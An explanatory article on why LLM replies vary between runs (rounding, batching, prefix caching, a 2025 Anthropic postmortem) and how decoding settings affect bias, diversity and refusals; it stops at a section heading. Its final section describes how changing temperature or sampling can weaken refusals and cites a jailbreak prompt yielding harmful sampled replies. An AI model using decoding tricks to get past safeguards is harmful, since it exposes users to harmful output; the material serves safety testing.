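Models usually compute in 16-bit formats such as BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in different orders. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, because 0.0016 is less than half the gap, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again for the same reason. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result here, although other sums can still differ in the last digit.

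BF16 rounding steps are larger for larger numbers. Between 16 and 32, each step is 0.125. Yuan and colleagues show a point where two greedy replies to the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, so a change of one rounding step was probably enough to eliminate it.

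Such flips are rare per token, but a whole reply often contains at least one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, had a small fine-tuned Qwen model answer 256 GSM8K questions with greedy decoding, both one at a time and in batches of 32. They counted 197 flips in roughly 30,000 tokens, or about 0.65 percent. If each token flipped independently at this rate, a reply of average length (119 tokens) would have a 54 percent chance of at least one flip, which is close to the 53.8 percent of replies that differed in the test.

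One flip is usually enough to change the rest of the text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests on Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched. After the first difference, most pairs of replies disagreed again almost immediately. (This comparison goes position by position, so a single extra word can make two similar texts look very different.)

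### Why batch size matters more than concurrency

Some GPU operations add numbers in whatever order the cores finish, so their results can vary between runs. This is often given as the reason the same request gets different replies, but a language model normally doesn't need these operations to generate text, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits every time, although the cores were working in parallel.

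The order of addition depends on the size of the batch. When there are many requests, each core can do complete sums for different requests. When there are few, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and adds up the partial results. Each method gives the same answer every time, but the two methods' answers can differ in their last digits.

A server that received the same requests in the same batches would therefore return the same replies. But a user controls only one of those requests, and the others arrive unpredictably, so the user's replies vary for no visible reason. Replies can also vary this way on CPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

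To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model, using greedy decoding and 1,000-token replies. The model produced 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 replies. At the next token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City", so most of the 80 versions diverged later.

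The test was then repeated with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a program that performs one operation on the chip, and a batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This time all 1,000 replies were identical, which is strong evidence that batch size had caused the differences.

The effect can also disappear by accident, because the software chooses among only a few ways of ordering a sum. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that with sequences of 512 tokens, changing the batch size did not change one Qwen model's logits. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54 percent of positions, while a batch of 32 did not change it at any position. A developer who tested only one length could wrongly conclude that a system always gives repeatable replies.

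Concurrency affects replies in some engines. In a comparison of inference engines, Pape and colleagues found that LMDeploy broke exact ties between tokens according to which parallel operation finished first. When they made it always choose the token with the lowest ID number, as the reference library does, a reasoning model's score on GPQA Diamond fell by 3.54 points, a net loss of seven questions out of 198.

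### Prefix caching can change a reply too

Batching can't explain differences between requests that run alone. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested whether prefix caching, the reuse of stored keys and values from earlier requests, could cause them. The test used 80 episodes from a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by calling simulated tools. Each episode took about ten requests, and each request repeated the whole conversation so far. The requests ran one at a time, with greedy decoding and a fixed seed.

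With prefix caching off, repeating the whole workload reproduced every token and its reported probability. This held for all ten combinations of engine, model and weight format, a total of 277,280 tokens. With caching on, many episodes took a different course from the uncached version. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the engine llama.cpp, averaged over ten different orders of the episodes:

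| Weights | Episodes that differed | Median change in the gap between the top two logits |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 0.028 |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 0.16 |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 0.14 |

The last column comes from a single order. The vLLM engine, tested only with 16-bit weights, also gave different results with caching on, in 62.5 percent of episodes with the same model and 53.8 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. An episode counted as different if even one token changed, so these figures don't measure how often the agent's actions differed in an important way.

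The likely reason is that the two routes process the same tokens in groups of different sizes. The cached keys and values of an earlier reply were computed during decoding, one token at a time. Without the cache, the engine recomputes them during prefill, many tokens at once. When the weights are quantized (stored in fewer bits), llama.cpp runs one kernel for up to eight tokens and another for longer inputs on the chip used in the test.

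Quantization could increase divergence by creating more near-ties or by making the numerical disturbance larger. In the experiment, the share of near-ties hardly changed, but the disturbance grew several times larger. When the 4-bit weights were converted back to 16 bits, keeping their rounded values, and run through the 16-bit kernels, divergence fell from 81.9 to 33.4 percent. This was close to the original 16-bit model's 37.5 percent on the same episode orders. The extra divergence therefore came mainly from llama.cpp's arithmetic for quantized weights. Other engines may behave differently.

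Two runs with caching on can also differ, because the cache contains whatever the server processed earlier. By default, llama.cpp keeps a second cache of whole conversations. Repeating a run of the 4-bit model changed 38.8 percent of episodes with this second cache on, compared with one episode in 80 with it off. When the cache was restored to the same state before each attempt, cached replies repeated exactly, and so did uncached ones, but the cached replies still differed from the uncached ones.

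Caching had no detectable effect on average accuracy in a separate test on GSM8K, which was used because the agents solved too few of the 80 episodes for a useful comparison. In 20 of 1,300 pairs of cached and uncached answers, only one of the two answers was right. The cached answer was right in 13 of those pairs and the uncached answer in seven, a net gain of 0.46 percentage points with caching that could easily be due to chance. The first version of the scoring program had counted about four times as many differences because it marked correct answers wrong if they were in an unexpected format.

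### How far scores can move

Large changes in accuracy are most likely when a reasoning model generates a long text and the test is small. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME 2024 across the set-ups was 9.15 points with BF16 and zero with FP32.

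The AIME figure is less alarming than it looks because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On MATH-500, the standard deviation for the same model was 1.04 points. But more than 90 percent of its MATH-500 replies differed between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. The average score can therefore stay almost the same even when many individual replies change. The model's AIME replies also varied in length by about 9,000 tokens for a typical problem, perhaps partly because small reasoning models can get stuck in loops under greedy decoding.

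Differences between engines can be larger still, but rounding isn't always to blame. Pape and colleagues traced much of their 16.6-point gap on GSM8K to two hidden defaults in Ollama. It added an extra beginning-of-sequence token to the prompt, and it applied a repetition penalty of 1.1. Removing the token raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 7.35 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.67. (The two gains add up to more than the gap, so they probably overlap.)

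A second comparison also points to prompt handling. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, tested three models with about one billion parameters each in five software frameworks. Under greedy decoding, using LangChain, a tool for building applications, changed Llama 3.2 1B's scores by an average of 4.9 points, although it ran the same weights on the same underlying engine as the reference. Gemma 3 1B's scores changed by only 0.2 points. A framework that matches the reference for one model may therefore not match it for another.

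Rounding also affects sampled replies. If a token has probability p and its logit changes by a small amount δ, its probability changes by about p(1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.125, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 0.03, and a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.001. Consistent with this, *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. Replies can differ even with a fixed seed, because a small change in probabilities can move the boundary between two tokens from one side of the random draw to the other.

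### Ways to make replies repeatable

The main remedies differ in what they guarantee and who pays for them:

| Remedy | Result | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Identical replies at any batch size | 24 to 36% lower throughput in SGLang |
| LLM-42 | Identical replies for selected requests | About 2% lower throughput with one such request in 11 |
| FP32 arithmetic | Differences become rare | About twice the memory and time |
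| Training for wider gaps | 38.1% of replies differ instead of 53.8% | 2.9 points of accuracy |

Batch-invariant kernels do without some of the methods that make GPUs fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with batch-invariant ones, after an improvement to the attention kernel. Attention was the hardest part to make batch-invariant because its sums run over all the tokens so far. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 in one batch and use a different number of pieces in another. The batch-invariant version fixes the piece size, for example at 256 tokens, so 1,000 tokens are always divided into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. To keep results the same with prefix caching, kernels must also treat cached and newly processed tokens alike. According to *Same Request, Different Answer*,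 SGLang's deterministic mode does this with two of its three attention implementations.

Making one reply repeatable slows every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues had SGLang process 11 requests together at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable reply, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the speed dropped to 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42, avoids this with a method similar to speculative decoding:

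1. Generate a few dozen tokens with the ordinary fast kernels.
2. Process these tokens again in parallel, in a group whose size is always the same, so that the order of the sums is fixed.
3. Keep the tokens up to the first mismatch, and replace the mismatched token with the one from the check.
4. Overwrite the new KV cache entries with those from the check, and continue from there.

LLM-42 uses the same model for the draft and the check, so they nearly always agree. When one request in 11 had to be repeatable, it generated 911 tokens per second. Even when every request had to be repeatable, it discarded and regenerated at most 11 percent of tokens. The evaluation covered only Llama 3.1 8B, and on one workload where every request had to be repeatable, LLM-42 was 6 percent slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. It is still the most promising of these options for a server with mixed traffic.

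Higher precision makes the rounding steps smaller, so fewer near-ties flip. FP16, another 16-bit format, has steps an eighth the size of BF16's, and FP32's steps are 8,192 times smaller than FP16's. In 32,640 predictions by a small Qwen model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 flips with BF16, 45 with FP16 and none with FP32. FP16 needs no more memory than BF16, so it is worth trying if the model supports it. LayerCast, a compromise from Yuan and colleagues, stores weights in 16 bits and converts each to 32 bits just before using it. It used 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of replies diverged.

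The last remedy is to fine-tune the model to produce fewer near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this by adding a penalty, max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂)), where z₁ and z₂ are the top two logits and m is the smallest gap they wanted. Near-ties became less common, but the remaining ones flipped as easily as before, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 35.9 to 33.1 percent. Since rounding seems to have little effect on average accuracy, this partial fix isn't worth losing almost three points.

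### Whether identical replies should be the goal

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that language models shouldn't always give the same reply to the same request, at least by default. A language model defines a distribution over replies, and a single fixed reply hides the model's uncertainty, other valid ways to solve a problem, and rare failures. They distinguish three goals: identical text, a stable distribution of replies, and a stable meaning. They would aim for the last two in most deployments, but they accept that identical text is useful for debugging, regression tests (which check that an update hasn't broken anything) and some audits.

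In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues had 17 models classify sentences in their original form and after rewording. They compared a single greedy answer with a majority vote among ten sampled answers. With voting, the Claude model they tested kept 85 to 91 percent of its original accuracy on the reworded sentences, compared with 79 to 82 percent under greedy decoding. This is a good argument for drawing several samples, but it isn't evidence against batch-invariant kernels, because the researchers didn't compare them with ordinary ones.

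Repeatable arithmetic is also compatible with random sampling. According to Gond and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode can add noise that depends only on the seed and the input to the logits. Ten seeds can then produce ten different replies, which preserves the variety that Joshi and colleagues value, and a tester can reproduce each reply later, including any failure.

Reproducibility matters most when someone has to find the cause of a change. If a reply gets worse after a developer edits the prompt, and the system isn't repeatable, the developer can't be sure the edit was responsible. Reproducibility can also matter in reinforcement learning, where one program often generates replies and another uses them to update the model. Rounding differences between the two programs can build up. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when nothing corrected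 for these differences. Training went smoothly when both programs produced identical numbers, but it also went smoothly with a standard statistical correction, so identical arithmetic was helpful but not essential.

Giving up a quarter of the server's capacity to get identical wording is rarely worthwhile for an ordinary chat service, but it often is for evaluations, audits and bug reports, which are usually a small part of the traffic.

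### Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025

Replies can also change because something is broken. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in late summer 2025. Users noticed that Claude's replies had become worse, but their reports were inconsistent because each fault affected different models and platforms on different dates.

One was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a context window of one million tokens. At first this affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up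 messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a long run of bad replies while others noticed nothing.

The other two faults were in token generation. On August 25, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers that occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The company reversed the change on September 2.

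The remaining fault, which dates back to December 2024, could remove the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic's software computed token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chip, moved some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable. In a simplified example, the top token has a probability of 0.642, which BF16 rounds to 0.6406. If one step finds the maximum in 32 bits and another keeps only tokens whose BF16 value reaches that maximum, the top token is removed because 0.6406 is below 0.642. Engineers added a workaround for temperature zero, where they had seen the problem.

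In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both August 25 and 26), Anthropic installed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround. This exposed a different bug, which affected approximate top-k, an operation that saves time by finding the most probable tokens without sorting them exactly. It should make mistakes only among the least probable candidates, where they hardly matter. But with certain batch sizes and model configurations, a compiler bug made it return completely wrong results, and it could leave out the most probable token.

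In the *Origin of Species* example, dropping "Charles" would raise the chance of "Alfred" from 3.2 to 9.0 percent after rescaling. The damage is worse when the dropped token had nearly all the probability, because the software then has to choose among very unlikely tokens. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12, then switched to exact top-k, which is slightly less efficient.

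Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a strange token in the middle of a reply may not make the final answer wrong. The tests were also noisy: on 1,000 questions with 90 percent accuracy, chance alone gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a fault that spoiled 0.8 percent of replies would be almost impossible to detect. The top-k bug was especially hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made examples harder to find. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

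### An order of checks

Cheap checks should come first, since a changed prompt or setting is easier to find than a rounding difference.

1. **Compare the inputs as tokens.** Look for a changed date, system prompt or chat template, and for an extra beginning-of-sequence token. Two prompts that look the same on screen can differ here.
2. **Compare the versions and settings.** These include the model, weight format, engine, length limit and any penalties that the engine applies by default. On a hosted service, record the date and any version identifier in the response.
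3. **Remove the randomness.** Use greedy decoding or a fixed seed. If the service allows neither, generate many replies on each occasion and compare how often the problem occurs.
4. **Find the first token that differs, and check how close the top two logits were.** In the prefix-caching study's 4-bit test, 14 of the 33 tokens with a gap between 0.03 and 0.1 flipped, compared with 4 of 629 with a gap between 1 and 3, and none of the 8,038 with a larger gap. A flip across a large gap suggests a different input or a bug.
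5. **Run the request alone several times, with all caching off.** If the replies now match, turn prefix caching back on, then any server-level cache, then other traffic, testing after each step. Restarting the server between runs also clears the cache.
6. **If replies still differ when the request runs alone, change the machine or the engine.** Try the same number and type of GPUs as before, then FP32, then a reference library. A difference that survives in FP32 is unlikely to be ordinary rounding.

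Turning off every cache permanently is rarely necessary. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, disabling only llama.cpp's server-level cache raised the average time per request from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds, while recomputing every prompt raised it to 0.871 seconds. Developers who can't control the server, as with most hosted models, can send a fixed set of prompts every day and keep the replies. If the rate of errors or odd characters suddenly changes, they can compare the date of the change with the provider's updates.

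## How decoding can amplify or hide bias

Rounding changes replies unpredictably, but decoding settings can shift them in a consistent direction. Settings that favour probable tokens give more users the model's most common answer. This matters when the possible answers portray people differently.

Suppose a model is writing about an engineer of unknown gender and gives "he" a probability of 70 percent and "she" 30 percent. How often users see each word depends on the decoding method:

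| Method | "He" | "She" |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| Majority vote among five samples | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Temperature 2 | 60.4% | 39.6% |

If "he" has a probability of 70 percent and the rarer word has 30 percent, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of "he" to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5 percent. Truncation can remove the rarer word entirely. Top-p 0.7 would leave only "he", and so would top-p 0.9 if the split were 95 to 5.

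These figures are exact when a single token determines the engineer's gender. In a whole reply, many different wordings can reveal it, and temperature changes each token's distribution separately. Low temperatures amplify the most probable token, which may not belong to the most common group. Suppose the reply starts with a first name, and seven men's names have a probability of 10 percent each while one woman's name has 30 percent. Greedy decoding always describes a woman. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the share of men from 70 to 44 percent, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 80 percent.

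"Bias" can also mean several things, and a change in decoding can improve one while making another worse:

- **Representation:** do groups appear in proportion to some benchmark, such as the share of women among real engineers?
- **Regard:** does the model describe different groups equally favourably?
- **Individual decisions:** does the outcome for one person change when only their group changes?

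### Representation

An early study of translation found that beam search favoured the more common gender. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared beam search with sampling for German–English translation. Beam search normally scores much higher on BLEU, so they trained its model for only a third of one pass through the data to bring both systems to the same score, 16.2. Where the human translation had "she", the system produced it 35 percent of the time with sampling and 4 percent with beam search. For "her", the figures were 33 and 2 percent.

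Decoding alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a model with so little training may not have learned to handle rarer words. Fully trained models are better evidence. When they translated into English, where male pronouns were more common in the training data, lower temperatures and beam search shifted the output towards male pronouns. When they translated into German, the output shifted towards "sie", which was more common than "er". But "sie" can mean "they" or "you" as well as "she", so the German result is clearer evidence of a preference for frequent words than of gender bias.

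Current chat models can show little variety even without greedy decoding. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models generate over 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations at default temperatures. For most occupations, the models gave nearly all the workers the same gender. Compared with official statistics, white workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 and Asian workers by 12. The white shortfall is probably exaggerated, because the statistics can count one worker in two groups and the models did this less often. If decoding had only amplified the real majority, white workers would have been more common, so the models' own probabilities must differ from the statistics too.

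Raising the temperature may do little to correct a model's overuse of one answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. In 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1, it answered A every time. On some such tasks, the top two logits were 14 or more apart. With a gap of 14, the second option would appear about once in 1,100 replies even at a temperature of 2, the highest the service allowed, and a 70/30 split would need a temperature of nearly 17.

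Training to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues measured the distance between requested and actual distributions on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The distance averaged 0.20 for the original Qwen2.5 7B and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version. Llama and Mistral models showed smaller increases, but the tuned Llama model came closer to a 70/30 split than the original did.

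There is less evidence about reasoning models. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) tested which pronouns GPT-OSS-20B chose at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7. The choices changed only modestly, although they matched cultural stereotypes less closely at 0.7 when there was no priming sentence.

### Regard

Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, studied how GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two early models without instruction training, continued openings such as "The man worked as". They generated 100 continuations per opening at each of many settings for temperature, top-k and top-p. One classifier then measured sentiment, and another measured regard, meaning how favourably a text presents a group. The table shows the percentage of texts with negative regard:

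| Change in setting | Group | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, temperature | Women | 15.6 | 28.1 |
| GPT-2, temperature | Men | 26.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-Neo, top-p | Christians | 14.2 | 34.9 |
| GPT-Neo, top-p | Atheists | 37.6 | 45.5 |

Raising the temperature narrowed the gap in negative texts between women and men from 11.0 to 4.8 points, but only because negative texts about women increased faster than those about men. A developer who looked only at the gap would conclude that the model had become fairer, although it was producing more negative text about both groups. Decoding settings could also change which group was described more negatively. For GPT-2, the order of Christians and Muslims on negative sentiment reversed at a top-p of about 0.65.

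*Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate fairness in generative models, reports a smaller effect in a more recent test. Sampling with a temperature of 0.7 and top-p 0.95 changed the share of texts with stereotyped keywords by between −0.2 and +2.3 points, depending on the group. A change of this size could still affect whether a model passes a test with a fixed limit.

### Bias, fluency or the classifier

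Higher temperatures make text less fluent, and a classifier trained on good English may misread it, so Dhamala and colleagues tested the effect of randomly swapping words in 1,489 good sentences. Swapping 10 percent of the words reduced the share classified as showing negative regard from 23.89 to 23.70 percent, and swapping 50 percent reduced it to 21.72 percent. Because scrambling lowered the share, it can't explain the increases in the table. The classifiers' results also correlated with human labels on 164 poor-quality texts, at 0.72 for regard and 0.51 for sentiment.

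These checks don't settle the question, because swapping words keeps the vocabulary the same, while raising the temperature changes it. Dhamala and colleagues also conclude that negativity and text quality are unrelated, but three of their four correlations for temperature were between −0.84 and −0.88, meaning that texts at settings readers rated lower tended to be more negative. The increase in negative text is probably real, but some of it may come from a general decline in quality rather than greater bias against particular groups.

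Comparisons between groups are more sensitive to generation settings. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, divided the average toxicity of texts about women by that of texts about men. With 10 new tokens per text, GPT-2's texts about women were more toxic than those about men at a temperature of 1 but less toxic at 0.6. At default settings, the ratio rose from 1.07 with 10 new tokens to 1.43 with 50.

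Changing the classifier could reverse the result even with the same decoding settings. For GPT-3 at a temperature of 1, one toxicity classifier gave a ratio of 1.83 and another gave 0.85. Some texts were counted as toxic for describing violence against a woman rather than for insulting her. Greedy decoding gave unusually high ratios, but Akyürek and colleagues had only one greedy text per prompt, compared with 20 sampled ones, so chance could have affected the greedy ratios more.

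A fairer comparison would use texts of equal length and have people rate them without knowing which decoding setting produced them. It would also report each group's rate, since the ratio between groups can improve even when both do worse.

### Individual decisions

Greedy decoding can either exaggerate or hide a difference in how a model treats two people. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or reject loans, and two applications differ only in the applicant's group. The table shows the gap in approval rates for two hypothetical models:

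| Probability of approval | Gap at T = 1 | Gap at T = 0.5 | Gap with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 20 points | 100 points |
| 95% and 75% | 20 points | 10 points | 0 points |

The second model has the larger underlying bias, but a test with greedy decoding would show none on these applications. The bias might appear only with weaker applications, where one group's probability falls below 50 percent first.

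Few studies vary the decoding settings of recent instruction-tuned models, and fewer still do so for reasoning models. Their results don't agree on a direction:

- In *FAIRGAMER* (2025), a test of models playing video-game characters, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's temperature from 0 to 1 improved its fairness score by at most about 5 percent.
- *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) found that a higher temperature lowered a bias score for standard models from 0.51 to 0.43, but it also lowered code quality from 0.71 to 0.65. Models with built-in reasoning hardly changed.
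- In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which used Nepali cultural examples, agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 between temperatures of 0 and 1. Bias in the models' own completions followed no steady trend.
- *DIF* (2025) took the most common of three answers at each temperature and found mostly noise.

There is therefore no general rule that a higher or lower temperature makes decisions fairer.

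### Bias from the scorer

In best-of-N sampling, the scorer can add a bias of its own. Suppose 30 percent of a model's translations use a feminine form, all are equally good, and the scorer gives masculine forms a tiny bonus. With five candidates, the software returns a feminine form only if all five are feminine, which happens 0.24 percent of the time. Real translations differ in quality, which weakens the effect.

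*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 automatic measures of translation quality on pairs of translations that differed only in grammatical gender. When the English sentence didn't reveal the person's gender, most of the measures scored the masculine version higher. When it did, ten of the 11 made between 1.13 and 1.81 times as many errors for women as for men. Using such scores to choose among candidate translations improved overall quality but amplified gender bias, so a developer who tracked only quality would miss the increase in bias.

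Reward models have similar problems. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes one that scored identical replies 0.243 higher on average when the prompt named a white person instead of a Black person. The bonus was 0.331 for replies that the language model had generated for white people and 0.153 for those it had generated for Black people. Because the bonus varies between replies, changing the race in the prompt can change which reply best-of-N selection picks. A constant bonus wouldn't affect the choice, because all the candidates answer the same prompt.

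The direction of a scorer's bias is hard to predict. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), one reward model showed almost no gender bias on one test, but on another it preferred gender stereotypes more strongly than the other four models tested. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that reward models' preferences between standard American English and African American English reversed depending on the task. A developer can't remove such a bias by adding a fixed correction to the score.

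### The same answer for many users

If a model using ordinary sampling gives one view on a question 70 percent of the time, about 300 of every 1,000 people who ask will get a different view. With greedy decoding, all 1,000 will get the more common view. Each person sees only one reply, so nobody notices that the other views are missing.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each generate 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests, at a temperature of 1 with top-p 0.9. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies to a request was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for replies to unrelated requests. Replies from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so switching providers may not give users a different answer.

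Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that replies to the same request naturally resemble one another. Even pairs of replies with clearly different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 only two to three times as often. Nobody has collected a matching set of human answers, so it is unclear whether people's answers would be more varied.

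The critique casts more doubt on the similarity scores than on the concern behind them. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of the replies compared time to a river. The comparison is also an old human cliché, but it would be little help to a group of writers who wanted fresh ideas.

Part of the cause may lie in the ratings that developers use for training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to prefer the more typical one. If typicality adds α log p_base(y | x) to a reply's reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, then among equally good replies the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

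p_base(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

When α equals β, γ is 2, and a 70/30 split between two replies becomes 84.5/15.5. Training would then have the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, before the user chooses any setting.

### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized Sampling, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, asks the model for several replies with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. The software can then pick one at random or according to the stated probabilities. On creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one reply at a time. People rated the variety of pairs of replies from 1 to 4:

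| Task | One reply per request | List of replies | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list provided nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse, so developers can try a plain list first. Rewording the request also helps. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling or unusual metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the replies they could classify, though the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase.

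Asking for a distribution also helps when researchers use a model to simulate public responses to a survey. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to 100 opinion questions with those of real respondents. Simulating 100 people one at a time gave an average error of 0.46 on the same 0-to-1 scale as before, while asking once for the whole distribution gave 0.22. Varying the wording and the order of the options reduced the one-at-a-time error to 0.36, which is useful when a simulation needs a separate answer for each person.

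But more variety doesn't guarantee fair representation. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give each a probability, the result closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. If a request about engineers worked the same way, the replies would include the women that greedy decoding leaves out, but only as often as they appear in the training text.

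## How sampling changes refusals

A refusal is a sequence of tokens like any other reply, so the same request can lead to a refusal in one sample and an answer in the next. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that changing the decoding settings alone could weaken the safeguards of open-weight models. Later studies have reached different conclusions about whether a higher temperature makes replies more harmful on average, but they generally found that it makes refusals less consistent.

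### Refusal as one branch of a distribution

Suppose the first token settles whether a model refuses. At a temperature of 1, the model refuses request A 90 percent of the time and request B 40 percent of the time. Other settings change these refusal rates:

| Setting | Request A | Request B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98.8% | 30.8% | 64.8% |
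| Temperature 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Temperature 2 | 75% | 44.9% | 60% |

Greedy decoding always refuses request A, even though the model has a 10 percent chance of answering it when sampling at a temperature of 1. Higher temperatures make an answer more likely. For request B, an answer is more likely than a refusal, so greedy decoding always answers, while sampling sometimes produces a refusal. Across the two requests, the model refuses more often on average at a temperature of 1 than under greedy decoding, but at that temperature it doesn't respond consistently to either request.

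Raising the temperature can affect request A more when there are many ways to start an answer. Suppose one refusal opening has a probability of 90 percent and ten answer openings have 1 percent each. At a temperature of 2, the answer openings have a combined probability of 51 percent. A single answer opening that started at 10 percent would rise only to 25 percent. Truncation can make refusal more likely. At a temperature of 1, top-p 0.9 would leave only the refusal opening.

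A test that uses only greedy decoding can miss harmful replies that sampling would produce. Joshi and colleagues describe a jailbreak prompt (one written to get around a model's safeguards) that got a safe greedy reply but some harmful sampled ones. They suggest that for some prompts, 1 to 10 percent of sampled replies may be harmful. At 5 percent, a test of the single greedy reply would find no harm, while 1,000 users who sent the same prompt and received sampled replies would get about 50 harmful ones.

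### How often refusals flip

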